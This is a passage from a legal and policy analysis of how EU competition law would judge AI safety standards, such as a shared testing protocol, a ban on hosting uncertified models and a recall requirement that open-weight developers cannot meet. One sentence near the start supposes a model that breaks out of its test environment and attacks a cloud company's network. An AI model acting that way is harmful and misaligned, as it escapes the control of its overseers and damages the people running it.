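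The defence works better when a model threatens the platform itself. In *Android Auto* the Court accepted that a dominant company may refuse access that would compromise its platform's security, but may not refuse just because nobody has yet built the technical connection. So a cloud company could probably refuse to run a model that had broken out of its test environment and attacked the company's network. It would find it harder to justify refusing a model because criminals might download it elsewhere.

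Whether a court believes the company may depend on its internal documents. AstraZeneca claimed that it had withdrawn a drug's authorisation to avoid the burden of monitoring side effects, but had no documents from the time to support this. A platform that excludes a model for safety should therefore record its tests and reasons when it makes the decision. It should not expect to keep damaging advice secret, because EU law does not protect communications with in-house lawyers in Commission investigations. EU Reporter's *Commission fines Teva €462.6 million over misuse of the patent system* notes that the Commission relied on such documents when it fined the drug company.

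### Misleading a regulator

A dominant company can also break Article 102 through what it tells public authorities. AstraZeneca gave patent offices misleading information about when Losec was first authorised for sale, to get protection it was not entitled to or that lasted too long. The Commission fined it €60 million in 2005, which the General Court later cut to €52.5 million.

AstraZeneca argued that its reading of the rules was reasonable. According to Chilling Competition's *ECJ's judgment in Case C-457/10 P AstraZeneca* (2012), the Court of Justice replied that the company should then have disclosed the facts behind that reading. The Court held that a legally defensible interpretation did not excuse highly misleading statements meant to lead the authorities into error.

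The Court did not require dominant companies to be infallible. It stressed that AstraZeneca's conduct had been consistent and highly misleading, and that each case depends on its circumstances. Judges have not yet decided where the line falls between an honest mistake and a campaign like AstraZeneca's. Wolters Kluwer expects authorities to need strong evidence of something close to fraud.

The Court was much stricter about effects. It was enough that the misleading statements could have restricted competition, even though some patent offices had spotted them before they did any harm. A dominant lab that hid results from the EU's AI Office to get a competitor's model restricted could therefore be liable even if the office was not misled.

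AstraZeneca's other abuse, which involved no false statement, was withdrawing the authorisation for Losec capsules in some countries. At the time, this stopped makers of cheaper copies from relying on that authorisation as a shortcut to their own. The medicines rules allowed the withdrawal, but the judges held that a dominant company cannot use a regulatory procedure to keep competitors out unless it has a legitimate reason.

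The EU's Code of Practice has a comparable shortcut. A signer can sometimes skip outside testing if its model is as safe as a reference model and the signer knows enough about that reference model. A dominant developer that stopped sharing this information only to block competitors would take a similar risk. But developers often have good reasons to keep it private, and *AstraZeneca* allows for such reasons.

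### Running down a rival's safety

In October 2024 the European Commission fined Teva €462.6 million over Copaxone, its multiple sclerosis medicine. Part of the case concerned patents. The rest concerned Synthon's cheaper competing medicine, which had the same active ingredient. Health authorities had approved it and confirmed that it was as safe and effective as Copaxone, but Teva spread misleading information about its safety to doctors and to the officials who decide which medicines public health systems pay for. EU Reporter says list prices fell by up to 80% once Synthon's medicine was on the market.

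The law firm GJE, in *Teva fined for misuse of EPO patent system*, reads the decision as treating the campaign against Synthon's medicine as a breach in itself. On that reading, the decision would be a precedent even for companies whose patents raise no concerns. But Teva has appealed to the General Court (T-19/25). It argues, among other things, that the Commission never showed that any of Teva's communications contained objectively misleading information likely to discredit competitors (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025).

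*Hoffmann-La Roche*, the case about exaggerating the risks of a cancer drug used in the eye, depended on an agreement between two companies. *Teva* concerns one company acting alone, so it is closer to the complaint that a single lab talks up the dangers of open models. That would be an abuse only if the lab were dominant and its statements were misleading. An accurate report that a competitor's safeguards are easy to remove is not an abuse, even if it helps the lab that publishes it.

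Misleading claims are also harder to prove in AI than in medicine. No authority certifies that an open model is as safe as a closed one, so a critic usually can't show that a lab contradicted an official finding. Tests by bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute could sometimes fill this gap. Suppose such a body found that a model gave no serious help with biological weapons, and a dominant lab then told hospitals the opposite without new evidence. The lab would be in roughly Teva's position.

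### Honest lobbying

Competition law lets a company ask for a law that would hurt its competitors. The US has an explicit rule on this from *Noerr* (1961), a case about railways that paid for a publicity campaign to win laws against trucking companies. The Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not forbid this, even if the railways wanted to destroy their competitors. EU courts have not announced such a broad immunity, but the result is usually similar because the legislature, not the company, decides whether to restrict competition.

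Law Times' *EU court fires warning on antitrust behaviour* explains that dominant companies may still use regulatory procedures to protect their position after *AstraZeneca*. AstraZeneca could lawfully apply for extra protection, but its conduct was abusive because it gave false information.

A lab can therefore argue, alone or with other labs, for a compute threshold that covers its closest competitor. Whether the labs' motives are selfish matters to voters but matters little to a competition authority. The labs would risk breaking competition law if they used the campaign as cover for a private agreement, for example to stop supplying companies that publish weights until the law passes.

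It is less certain that lying to a parliament counts as abuse. The European Commission treats misleading information given to public bodies as a strong sign of abuse, without exempting legislators. But in *AstraZeneca* the General Court considered it relevant that an authority may have little discretion or no duty to check what it is told. A parliament has wide discretion and also hears from opponents. A false claim in a hearing is therefore less likely than a false date on a form to cause a restriction by itself.

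Successful lobbying can expose a company to Article 102 later. The Commission counts licensing and authorisation requirements among the barriers to entry that point to dominance. If a lab persuaded legislators to license advanced models, and few competitors got a licence, the lab would find it harder to argue that the threat of new competitors limited its market power.

### When the law requires it

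The Court of Justice confirmed in *Ladbroke* (C-359/95 P, 1997) that companies are not liable under the competition rules for conduct that legislation compels. A British bookmaker in that case had complained about the organisation that held exclusive rights under French law to take off-track bets on horse races.

A company loses this protection if it has a real choice. The German telecoms regulator had approved the prices that Deutsche Telekom charged competitors for using its network. The Court held in 2010 (C-280/08 P) that Deutsche Telekom was still liable for leaving those competitors too small a margin, because it could have raised its own retail prices.

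Suppose a statute required developers to prevent foreseeable misuse of their models, and the leading labs agreed that this meant nobody should publish weights. The labs could not defend their agreement by citing the statute unless the statute itself banned publishing weights, because otherwise each lab could have found another way to comply.

National law that compels companies to break the EU competition rules can be set aside. In *CIF* (C-198/01, 2003), Italian law had required match manufacturers to share out production among themselves. The Court held that Italy's competition authority had to disregard such a law. The authority could not fine the companies for what the law had forced them to do, but it could fine them if they continued after its decision became final.

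### Can a state let competitors write the rules?

EU member states may not require or encourage agreements that break Article 101. They also may not hand economic decisions to private companies and give the result the force of law. A state can still ask an industry for a draft, as the Court of Justice accepted in *Arduino* (C-35/99, 2002). The Italian bar had proposed a scale of lawyers' fees, but the minister could change it and had to consult other public bodies, so the state kept the final decision.

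In *API*, the case about minimum road-haulage costs, Italy had not kept enough control over the industry-dominated body that set the costs. The law gave that body no precise public interest criteria to follow, so nothing ensured that it would act for the public rather than for hauliers.

The same question would arise if a member state allowed the sale only of models with a particular private certificate. A law that named the labs' planned Standards Authority and accepted whatever it decided would be easy to challenge. The law would be much safer if it set the criteria itself, let officials overrule the certifier and accepted equivalent tests. The AI Act is harder to challenge on this ground, partly because it is EU law and the rule on delegation is addressed to member states. The European Commission also reviews harmonised standards before they gain legal effect.

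### Challenging the measure itself

A company harmed by a law that competition rules don't cover can still argue that the law is disproportionate or treats similar companies differently without good reason. A small developer can rarely challenge an EU statute directly in the EU's courts, because it usually has to show that the statute affects it individually. It can instead raise the point in a national court, which can refer the question to the Court of Justice, but a start-up may run out of money before it gets a ruling.

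Free-movement law can be a better route when a private certificate keeps a company from another member state out of a market. In *Fra.bo* (C-171/11, 2012), the Italian manufacturer Fra.bo sold copper fittings for water pipes in Germany, where a private association, the DVGW, certified them. The DVGW withdrew the certificate because Fra.bo had not supplied a successful result from a new test, which exposed the fitting's seal to boiling water for 3,000 hours.

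The DVGW was a non-profit body that the German state neither funded nor controlled. But German law presumed that certified fittings met legal requirements, only the DVGW could certify them, and almost all German customers bought certified ones. The Court therefore held that the rules on free movement of goods applied to the DVGW as they would to a state. The Court did not decide whether the test was justified.

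The main advantage of this route is that nobody had to prove that the DVGW was dominant or had made an anticompetitive agreement. A French open-weight developer could use a similar argument if German law gave special status to a private AI certificate that the developer could not get. Its model would probably count as a service, not goods, but the Court has applied the rules on services to private bodies' collective rules since *Walrave* (36/74, 1974). The route is much less useful to a German developer with only German customers, or to a Chinese company with no establishment in the EU.

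### What competition authorities have said

Competition authorities can advise legislators even when nobody has broken the law. The CMA can tell British ministers how a proposed law would affect competition, and France's Autorité de la concurrence can publish opinions on its own initiative. Governments can ignore this advice, but the authorities giving it have no commercial interest in AI models.

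In its June 2024 opinion on generative AI, the French authority addressed the critics' worry by calling on the EU's AI Office and the French authorities to make sure that the AI Act did not hold back smaller companies, and that the largest ones did not misuse it to their advantage. The opinion warned about how officials apply the Act and did not find that anyone had misused it.

The CMA's first report on general-purpose models, in September 2023, also warned that poorly designed regulation could make it harder for newcomers to enter the market. Its principles included a lasting variety of business models, both open and closed. By April 2024 the CMA was more concerned about a few large technology companies, which were involved in over 90 partnerships and investments with AI developers and could restrict access to computing power or data.

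In July 2024 the European Commission, the UK's CMA and the two American antitrust agencies issued a joint statement on competition in AI. They said they would scrutinise claims that making AI products work together means sacrificing privacy or security. A platform that excludes open models for safety reasons should therefore expect these agencies to check its evidence.

The European Commission's September 2026 guidelines identify access to large, high-quality datasets and computing power as possible barriers to entry in AI. They do not single out AI safety rules, though their general point about licences would cover an AI licence. So the authorities take the risk of exclusion through regulation seriously, but most of their AI-specific concerns are about who controls chips, data and routes to customers.

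## How would EU law judge three AI safety standards, and what would change the result?

EU case law on standards is about cranes, cement and ships, so applying it to AI involves some guesswork. In each of the three hypothetical cases below, the leading labs together make 70% of European sales of advanced AI models. No single lab is necessarily dominant, so the cases depend on Article 101.

- Case A, the free protocol: a closed group of the leading labs writes a protocol for testing models. Anyone can download it without paying, and nobody has to use it.
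- Case B, the hosting ban: the same labs and the main cloud companies agree to refuse any model without the group's certificate.
- Case C, the withdrawal standard: a standards body that anyone can join adopts a safety standard. To get a certificate, a developer must be able to withdraw its model after release.

| | Free protocol (A) | Hosting ban (B) | Withdrawal standard (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there an agreement? | Yes | Yes | Yes, through the standards body |
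| Restriction by object? | No | Very probably | Probably not |
| Likely effects | Small, unless customers start to demand it | Uncertified developers lose their main route to customers | Open-weight developers lose customers who insist on the certificate |
| Can safety justify it? | Probably | Very unlikely | Perhaps for dangerous models, probably not for all |
| Verdict | Lawful | Unlawful | Unlawful if developers need the certificate to compete, otherwise lawful |
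| How sure? | Fairly sure | Almost certain | Unsure |

### The free protocol

Labs that settle on a common text have made an agreement under Article 101, even if none of them promises to use it. If one lab had written the protocol alone and the others had copied it from that lab's website, the article would not apply.

A shared way of testing models doesn't restrict competition by object. The bigger danger is what else the labs discuss at their meetings. The European Commission warns that companies can harm competition by exchanging information while they work on a standard. For example, labs that compare test plans for unreleased models can reveal their release dates to each other.

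The protocol is voluntary and free, but the closed group fails the Commission's condition that all competitors can take part. X/Open, the computer companies' Unix group, restricted competition for a similar reason even though it published its results. Much depends on whether hospitals require the protocol. If they accept other test reports, a small developer loses little by having had no say. If they insist on it, the labs have a head start, and they may have chosen tests that need tools only they own.

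In that case, the labs could probably still rely on Article 101(3). A common protocol lets customers compare models, and publishing it for free spreads the benefit. The labs would have to explain why they kept others out. The need to move quickly is a decent reason to exclude them from the first draft, but a poor reason to exclude them again from the second edition.

### The hosting ban

The labs and the cloud companies have plainly made an agreement. A cloud company that said nothing at the meeting would probably count as a party too, unless it publicly distanced itself from the plan or reported it.

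Under the ban, the labs help decide which of their competitors can reach customers through the main clouds. This is very close to the Commission's example of a trade association that presses other companies not to sell products that fail its standard. A court could probably still find a restriction by object even though the labs would say they were worried about weapons, not market share.

Even if a court disagreed, the ban would probably still be unlawful because of its effects on competition, as the Dutch crane-hire ban was. Suppose open-weight models account for 15% of sales, and 80% of those sales go through the main clouds. Without certificates, their developers would lose the channel for sales that make up 12% of the whole market.

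A restriction by object can't benefit from the public interest exception, so the labs could rely only on Article 101(3). They would have to show that the ban makes people safer and that no milder measure would be enough. The ban would hinder criminals who rent large machines, since the strongest open models need expensive hardware. But others would run the weights on their own servers, while hospitals and start-ups that rely on the big cloud companies would lose access. A cloud company could instead tell customers which models have a certificate, or report a dangerous model to the AI Office.

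The agreement would be void, so a cloud company could ignore its promise to the labs. The Commission could fine each party up to 10% of its yearly worldwide turnover, which would be €2 billion for a lab with a turnover of €20 billion. Developers that lost business could also sue for damages.

### The withdrawal standard

When companies adopt a standard through their own association, Article 101 covers the decision. The withdrawal standard applies to everyone and doesn't mention open weights, but no developer can withdraw copies that other people hold.

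The standard with the withdrawal rule is fairly similar to the Commission's example of a safety standard that a newcomer's equivalent product can't meet, which the Commission treats as a restriction by effect. If an email showed that the labs chose the rule to get rid of open models, the standard could be classified as a restriction by object.

Open drafting helps the standard's defenders but doesn't settle the matter, because open-weight developers might attend every meeting and still lose every vote. The European Commission expects the rules for allocating votes to be objective and non-discriminatory. If votes depended on revenue, the labs could outvote everyone else.

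A standard's effects depend on how much it changes what customers buy. If buyers who account for 40% of spending require the certificate, open-weight developers with 15% of sales could lose up to 6% of the market, assuming their customers are typical. Some of those buyers would have chosen a closed model anyway. EMC, the Swedish cement company, lost its case partly because there was no evidence that the standard had changed what customers bought.

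The hardest question is whether a model that nobody can recall is equivalent to one that its developer can withdraw. The standard's defenders can argue that testers miss things, so being able to withdraw a model is part of what makes it safe. Open-weight developers can answer that a harmless model needs no recall, and that a dangerous closed model may do damage before anyone withdraws it. Each argument is right about some models. The standard's weakness is that it treats all models alike, so even a small open-weight translation model would fail. The EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, calls for withdrawal only "as necessary".

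If developers can't compete without the certificate, the standard probably breaches Article 101. But none of the main precedents closely matches this case, and a court that gave more weight to the danger of missed faults could easily find no breach.

### Changing one feature at a time

The table shows what each change would do on its own.

| Change | Free protocol (A) | Hosting ban (B) | Withdrawal standard (C) |
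|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drafting group | Almost certainly lawful | Still unlawful | Already open |
| Let independent bodies certify | Little change | Slightly easier to defend, still probably unlawful | No change |
| Set a level of residual risk | Little change | Still unlawful | Probably lawful |
| Apply duties by tested capability | Less burden on small developers | Excludes fewer models, still probably unlawful | Probably lawful |
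| Fund tests for small developers | Less risk of harmful effects | Still unlawful | No change for open weights |
| Add an expiry date | Slightly safer | Helps only if the ban is very short and narrow | Slightly easier to defend |

The simplest way to make the hosting ban lawful is to drop the promise to refuse uncertified models and let each cloud company decide for itself. But one careless company might then host a model that all the others had rejected.

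### Opening the group and the certifier

Opening the drafting group would bring the free protocol within the Commission's conditions, as long as the procedure was also transparent. The labs would not have to give every outsider a vote. When IACS, the association of ship classification societies, announced a technical project, outside societies had a month to ask to join the discussions. IACS could charge only enough for its online forum to cover the forum's costs. An outsider could take a complaint about being shut out to a senior official, who had 14 days to decide, and then to an independent appeal board.

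Open drafting is slower. Many outsiders helped shape the EU's Code of Practice, and it appeared more than two months after the AI Act's deadline, though the number of participants was probably not the only reason for the delay. Two labs can move faster by themselves, and Felstead cites a 2025 pilot in which Anthropic and OpenAI evaluated each other's models.

It can also make the tests less safe or less useful. A detailed test of virology skills may help someone who wants to make a weapon, and developers can train their models on questions that leak. The group could publish its methods and leave the sensitive questions with a government institute, but outsiders would then have to trust results they couldn't fully check.

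Independent certification would slightly improve the hosting ban's chances under EU law, but the crane-hire case also requires a certification system to be open and to accept equivalent guarantees. Independent certification would not help open-weight developers under the withdrawal standard, because an honest certifier would have to fail them all.

Several proposals would introduce independent checks on AI developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors with access to confidential information examine the leading labs. The auditors would disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. A non-profit "auditor of auditors" could withdraw their accreditation. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), licensed verification organisations would assess very large developers.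 Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants the government to approve any private assessors and keep the power to act when they fail.

The main drawback is delay. In August 2026, David Sacks objected to Amodei's testing proposals, saying a regulator would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval" (Fortune, 2026). Suppose approved testers can handle 50 models a year but developers submit 60. After a year, ten models are waiting, and a newly submitted model waits more than ten weeks. A start-up may run out of money in that time. If testers rush to clear the queue, they will miss more dangers.

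Brundage and colleagues recognise that the number of auditors has to grow quickly without a drop in quality. Some of them work for organisations that evaluate models, such as METR and Apollo Research, which would probably get more work, so their claims about demand are worth checking. The queue for audits would still be a problem whoever did the testing.

To get a new testing body started, the labs might want to give it the sole right to certify. The European Commission accepts that this can be justified for a while if the body has to recover large start-up costs. The body's fee should be reasonable and proportionate to the cost of the test.

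### Setting a level of risk

Residual risk is the risk that remains after a developer applies its safeguards. If the withdrawal standard set a maximum level of residual risk, developers could choose how to meet it. Being able to withdraw a model would help a developer meet the limit but would no longer be essential. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) sorts the technical options for open models by stage, from choosing training data to monitoring after release.

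A neutral limit could still be much harder for open-weight developers to meet, because they can't correct a mistake. Roughly:

expected harm from a missed danger = chance that testers miss it × harm per month × months the model stays in use

In an invented example, testers have a 2% chance of missing a danger that would cause €50 million of harm a month. If a closed developer withdraws the model after two months, the expected harm is €2 million. If the model has open weights and people keep using it for 24 months, the expected harm is €24 million. To keep expected harm as low as the closed model's, the open model's testers would need to have no more than about a 0.17% chance of missing the danger. This disadvantage comes from the danger itself, so a court would probably accept a standard that reflects it much more readily than one that no open-weight developer could ever meet.

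Nobody can measure such small chances well. Testers have to consider the published model and every version that other people might make from it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists retraining, merging with other models and compression among the changes to test for, and finds that current off-the-shelf safeguards typically fail across this range. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the best methods for removing dangerous knowledge from a model withstand only several hundred steps of hostile retraining. How to estimate the worst case rigorously also remains unclear.

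Replacing the withdrawal rule with a residual-risk requirement would make the standard less crude but more vague. A developer knows immediately whether it could withdraw a model, but can't be sure how a certifier will judge its residual risk. A certifier close to the labs could use that uncertainty against their competitors. The change would also remove a safeguard against bad tests, so the required level should include a generous safety margin.

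OpenAI tried something similar before it published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes how the company assessed the model's resistance to tampering. On practical questions relevant to biological weapons, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. OpenAI could argue that the release added little risk because leading open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot scored about the same. A fixed limit, however, might have stopped all three companies' releases.

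American proposals also leave much about measurement to be decided later. Under the FRONTIER Act, assessors would judge whether a developer's safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A critique by the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that a separate OpenAI proposal for federal rules gave far more detail on overriding state laws than on measurement methods, thresholds and assessors. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends that open-weight developers invest in safeguards inside the model, but describes the methods as early-stage and technically demanding.

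### Starting from tested capability

Another way to repair the withdrawal standard would be to apply it only to models that tests show to be dangerous. The translation model would then be exempt, and the standard would be much easier to justify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) raises the question of whether some open-weight models should face special requirements or get special exemptions. A capability test would make that choice mostly unnecessary, since weak models would be exempt however their developers released them.

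Anthropic's testing proposal of July 2026 came close to this. The law firm Mishcon de Reya considers Anthropic's position defensible in principle but points out that the company is well capitalised. Anthropic can pay for tests that a smaller competitor can't. In a post archived by The Code, an Anthropic representative answered this kind of criticism by saying that the company had asked for stricter tests of frontier models than of less advanced ones, which helps challengers.

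That is true while the challengers stay behind, but a model can trail the leaders and still be dangerous. The line should therefore depend on what a model can do rather than on how far it trails the best one.

Officials can check a company's revenue or computing power from its records, but they can only learn a model's abilities by testing it, which costs more. A developer also may not know in advance whether its model is near the line. Anthropic itself used cheaper measures in June. According to Quartz (2026), its proposal covered models trained with over 10²⁵ operations by companies that had more than $500 million in AI revenue or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. This would exempt small developers, including any that had trained a small but dangerous model. A brief screening test for models below the computing line would catch some of these dangerous models at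 modest cost.

Some open-weight developers would be worse off under a capability rule. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reported that the Trump administration had exempted American open-weight models from its voluntary safety review. The exemption saves their developers time, but a model could be released with a problem the review would have caught, and nobody can recall an open-weight model after release. American closed developers could also fairly complain that a weaker closed model might face a review that a stronger open one avoids.

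### Paying for tests and setting an end date

Funding tests would help most if customers began to demand results under the free protocol. As an invented example, suppose 200 small developers each need €150,000 of testing a year, and the leading labs together have €60 billion in annual revenue. The testing would cost €30 million a year, or 0.05% of the labs' revenue. Covering this with a levy on the labs would keep fixed costs from driving small developers out, but a public body should distribute the money. If the labs paid their competitors' testers directly, they might learn about unreleased models or influence the results.

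A member state could also pay for the tests. EU rules let it give a company up to €300,000 over three years without the Commission's approval, but in this example that would cover only two years of tests. Money won't help an open-weight developer meet the withdrawal standard, because the developer can't retrieve every copy of its model.

Existing efforts come close to this but mostly fund other things. The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund supports independent research, and Felstead suggests that labs could share computing power for safety work, which would help smaller labs. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls on governments and industry to ensure evaluators have enough funding and access to models. Government institutes test some open models, including Kimi K3, at public expense, but they have good reason to choose the strongest models over those from the poorest developers.

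An expiry date would force the drafters to justify a standard again once technology or the market had changed. The Commission is more tolerant of temporary restrictions, such as a closed group that only does the early work. An expiry date would therefore help the withdrawal standard's case a little, though it wouldn't help a developer that goes bankrupt before the standard expires. It can also leave a dangerous period with no standard in force if negotiations over a replacement drag on.

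The early draft of the FRONTIER Act also had a time limit, but on its override of state laws. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the draft also required developers with over $500 million in revenue to undergo outside audits twice a year.

Certificates could also expire. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically when their main assumptions no longer hold, which can happen within days or weeks of an audit. This is good for safety because companies keep changing their hosted models, but every renewal is another fixed cost for small developers. Published weights don't change, so their certificate could reasonably last longer, but someone would have to repeat the test when a new way of removing safeguards appeared. If the model failed that test, it would lose its certificate, but this wouldn't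 remove the copies people had already downloaded.

### When an effective standard has to exclude

Suppose testers find that a model, after cheap retraining, gives a novice serious help in making a pandemic virus. Any standard that serves its main purpose will stop the developer from publishing those weights. Opening the drafting group or paying for the test won't change that.

The developer could still publish a safer version or offer the full model through a hosted service. A large company could do either, but a university group would probably need a partner with servers and security staff, and might have to give up some control or income. Customers that must keep their data on their own machines would lose access to the full model.

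EU competition law could accept this exclusion if the evidence was strong and the restriction covered only the dangerous release. After *Hilti*, the nail-gun case, the labs would face less legal risk if they left the decision to an authority. Public funding or a temporary licence for a safer model might reduce the developer's loss, but the developer still wouldn't get the open release it wanted.

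The public might get little in return if other countries didn't follow, and Anthropic acknowledges that testing would have to be global to be effective.
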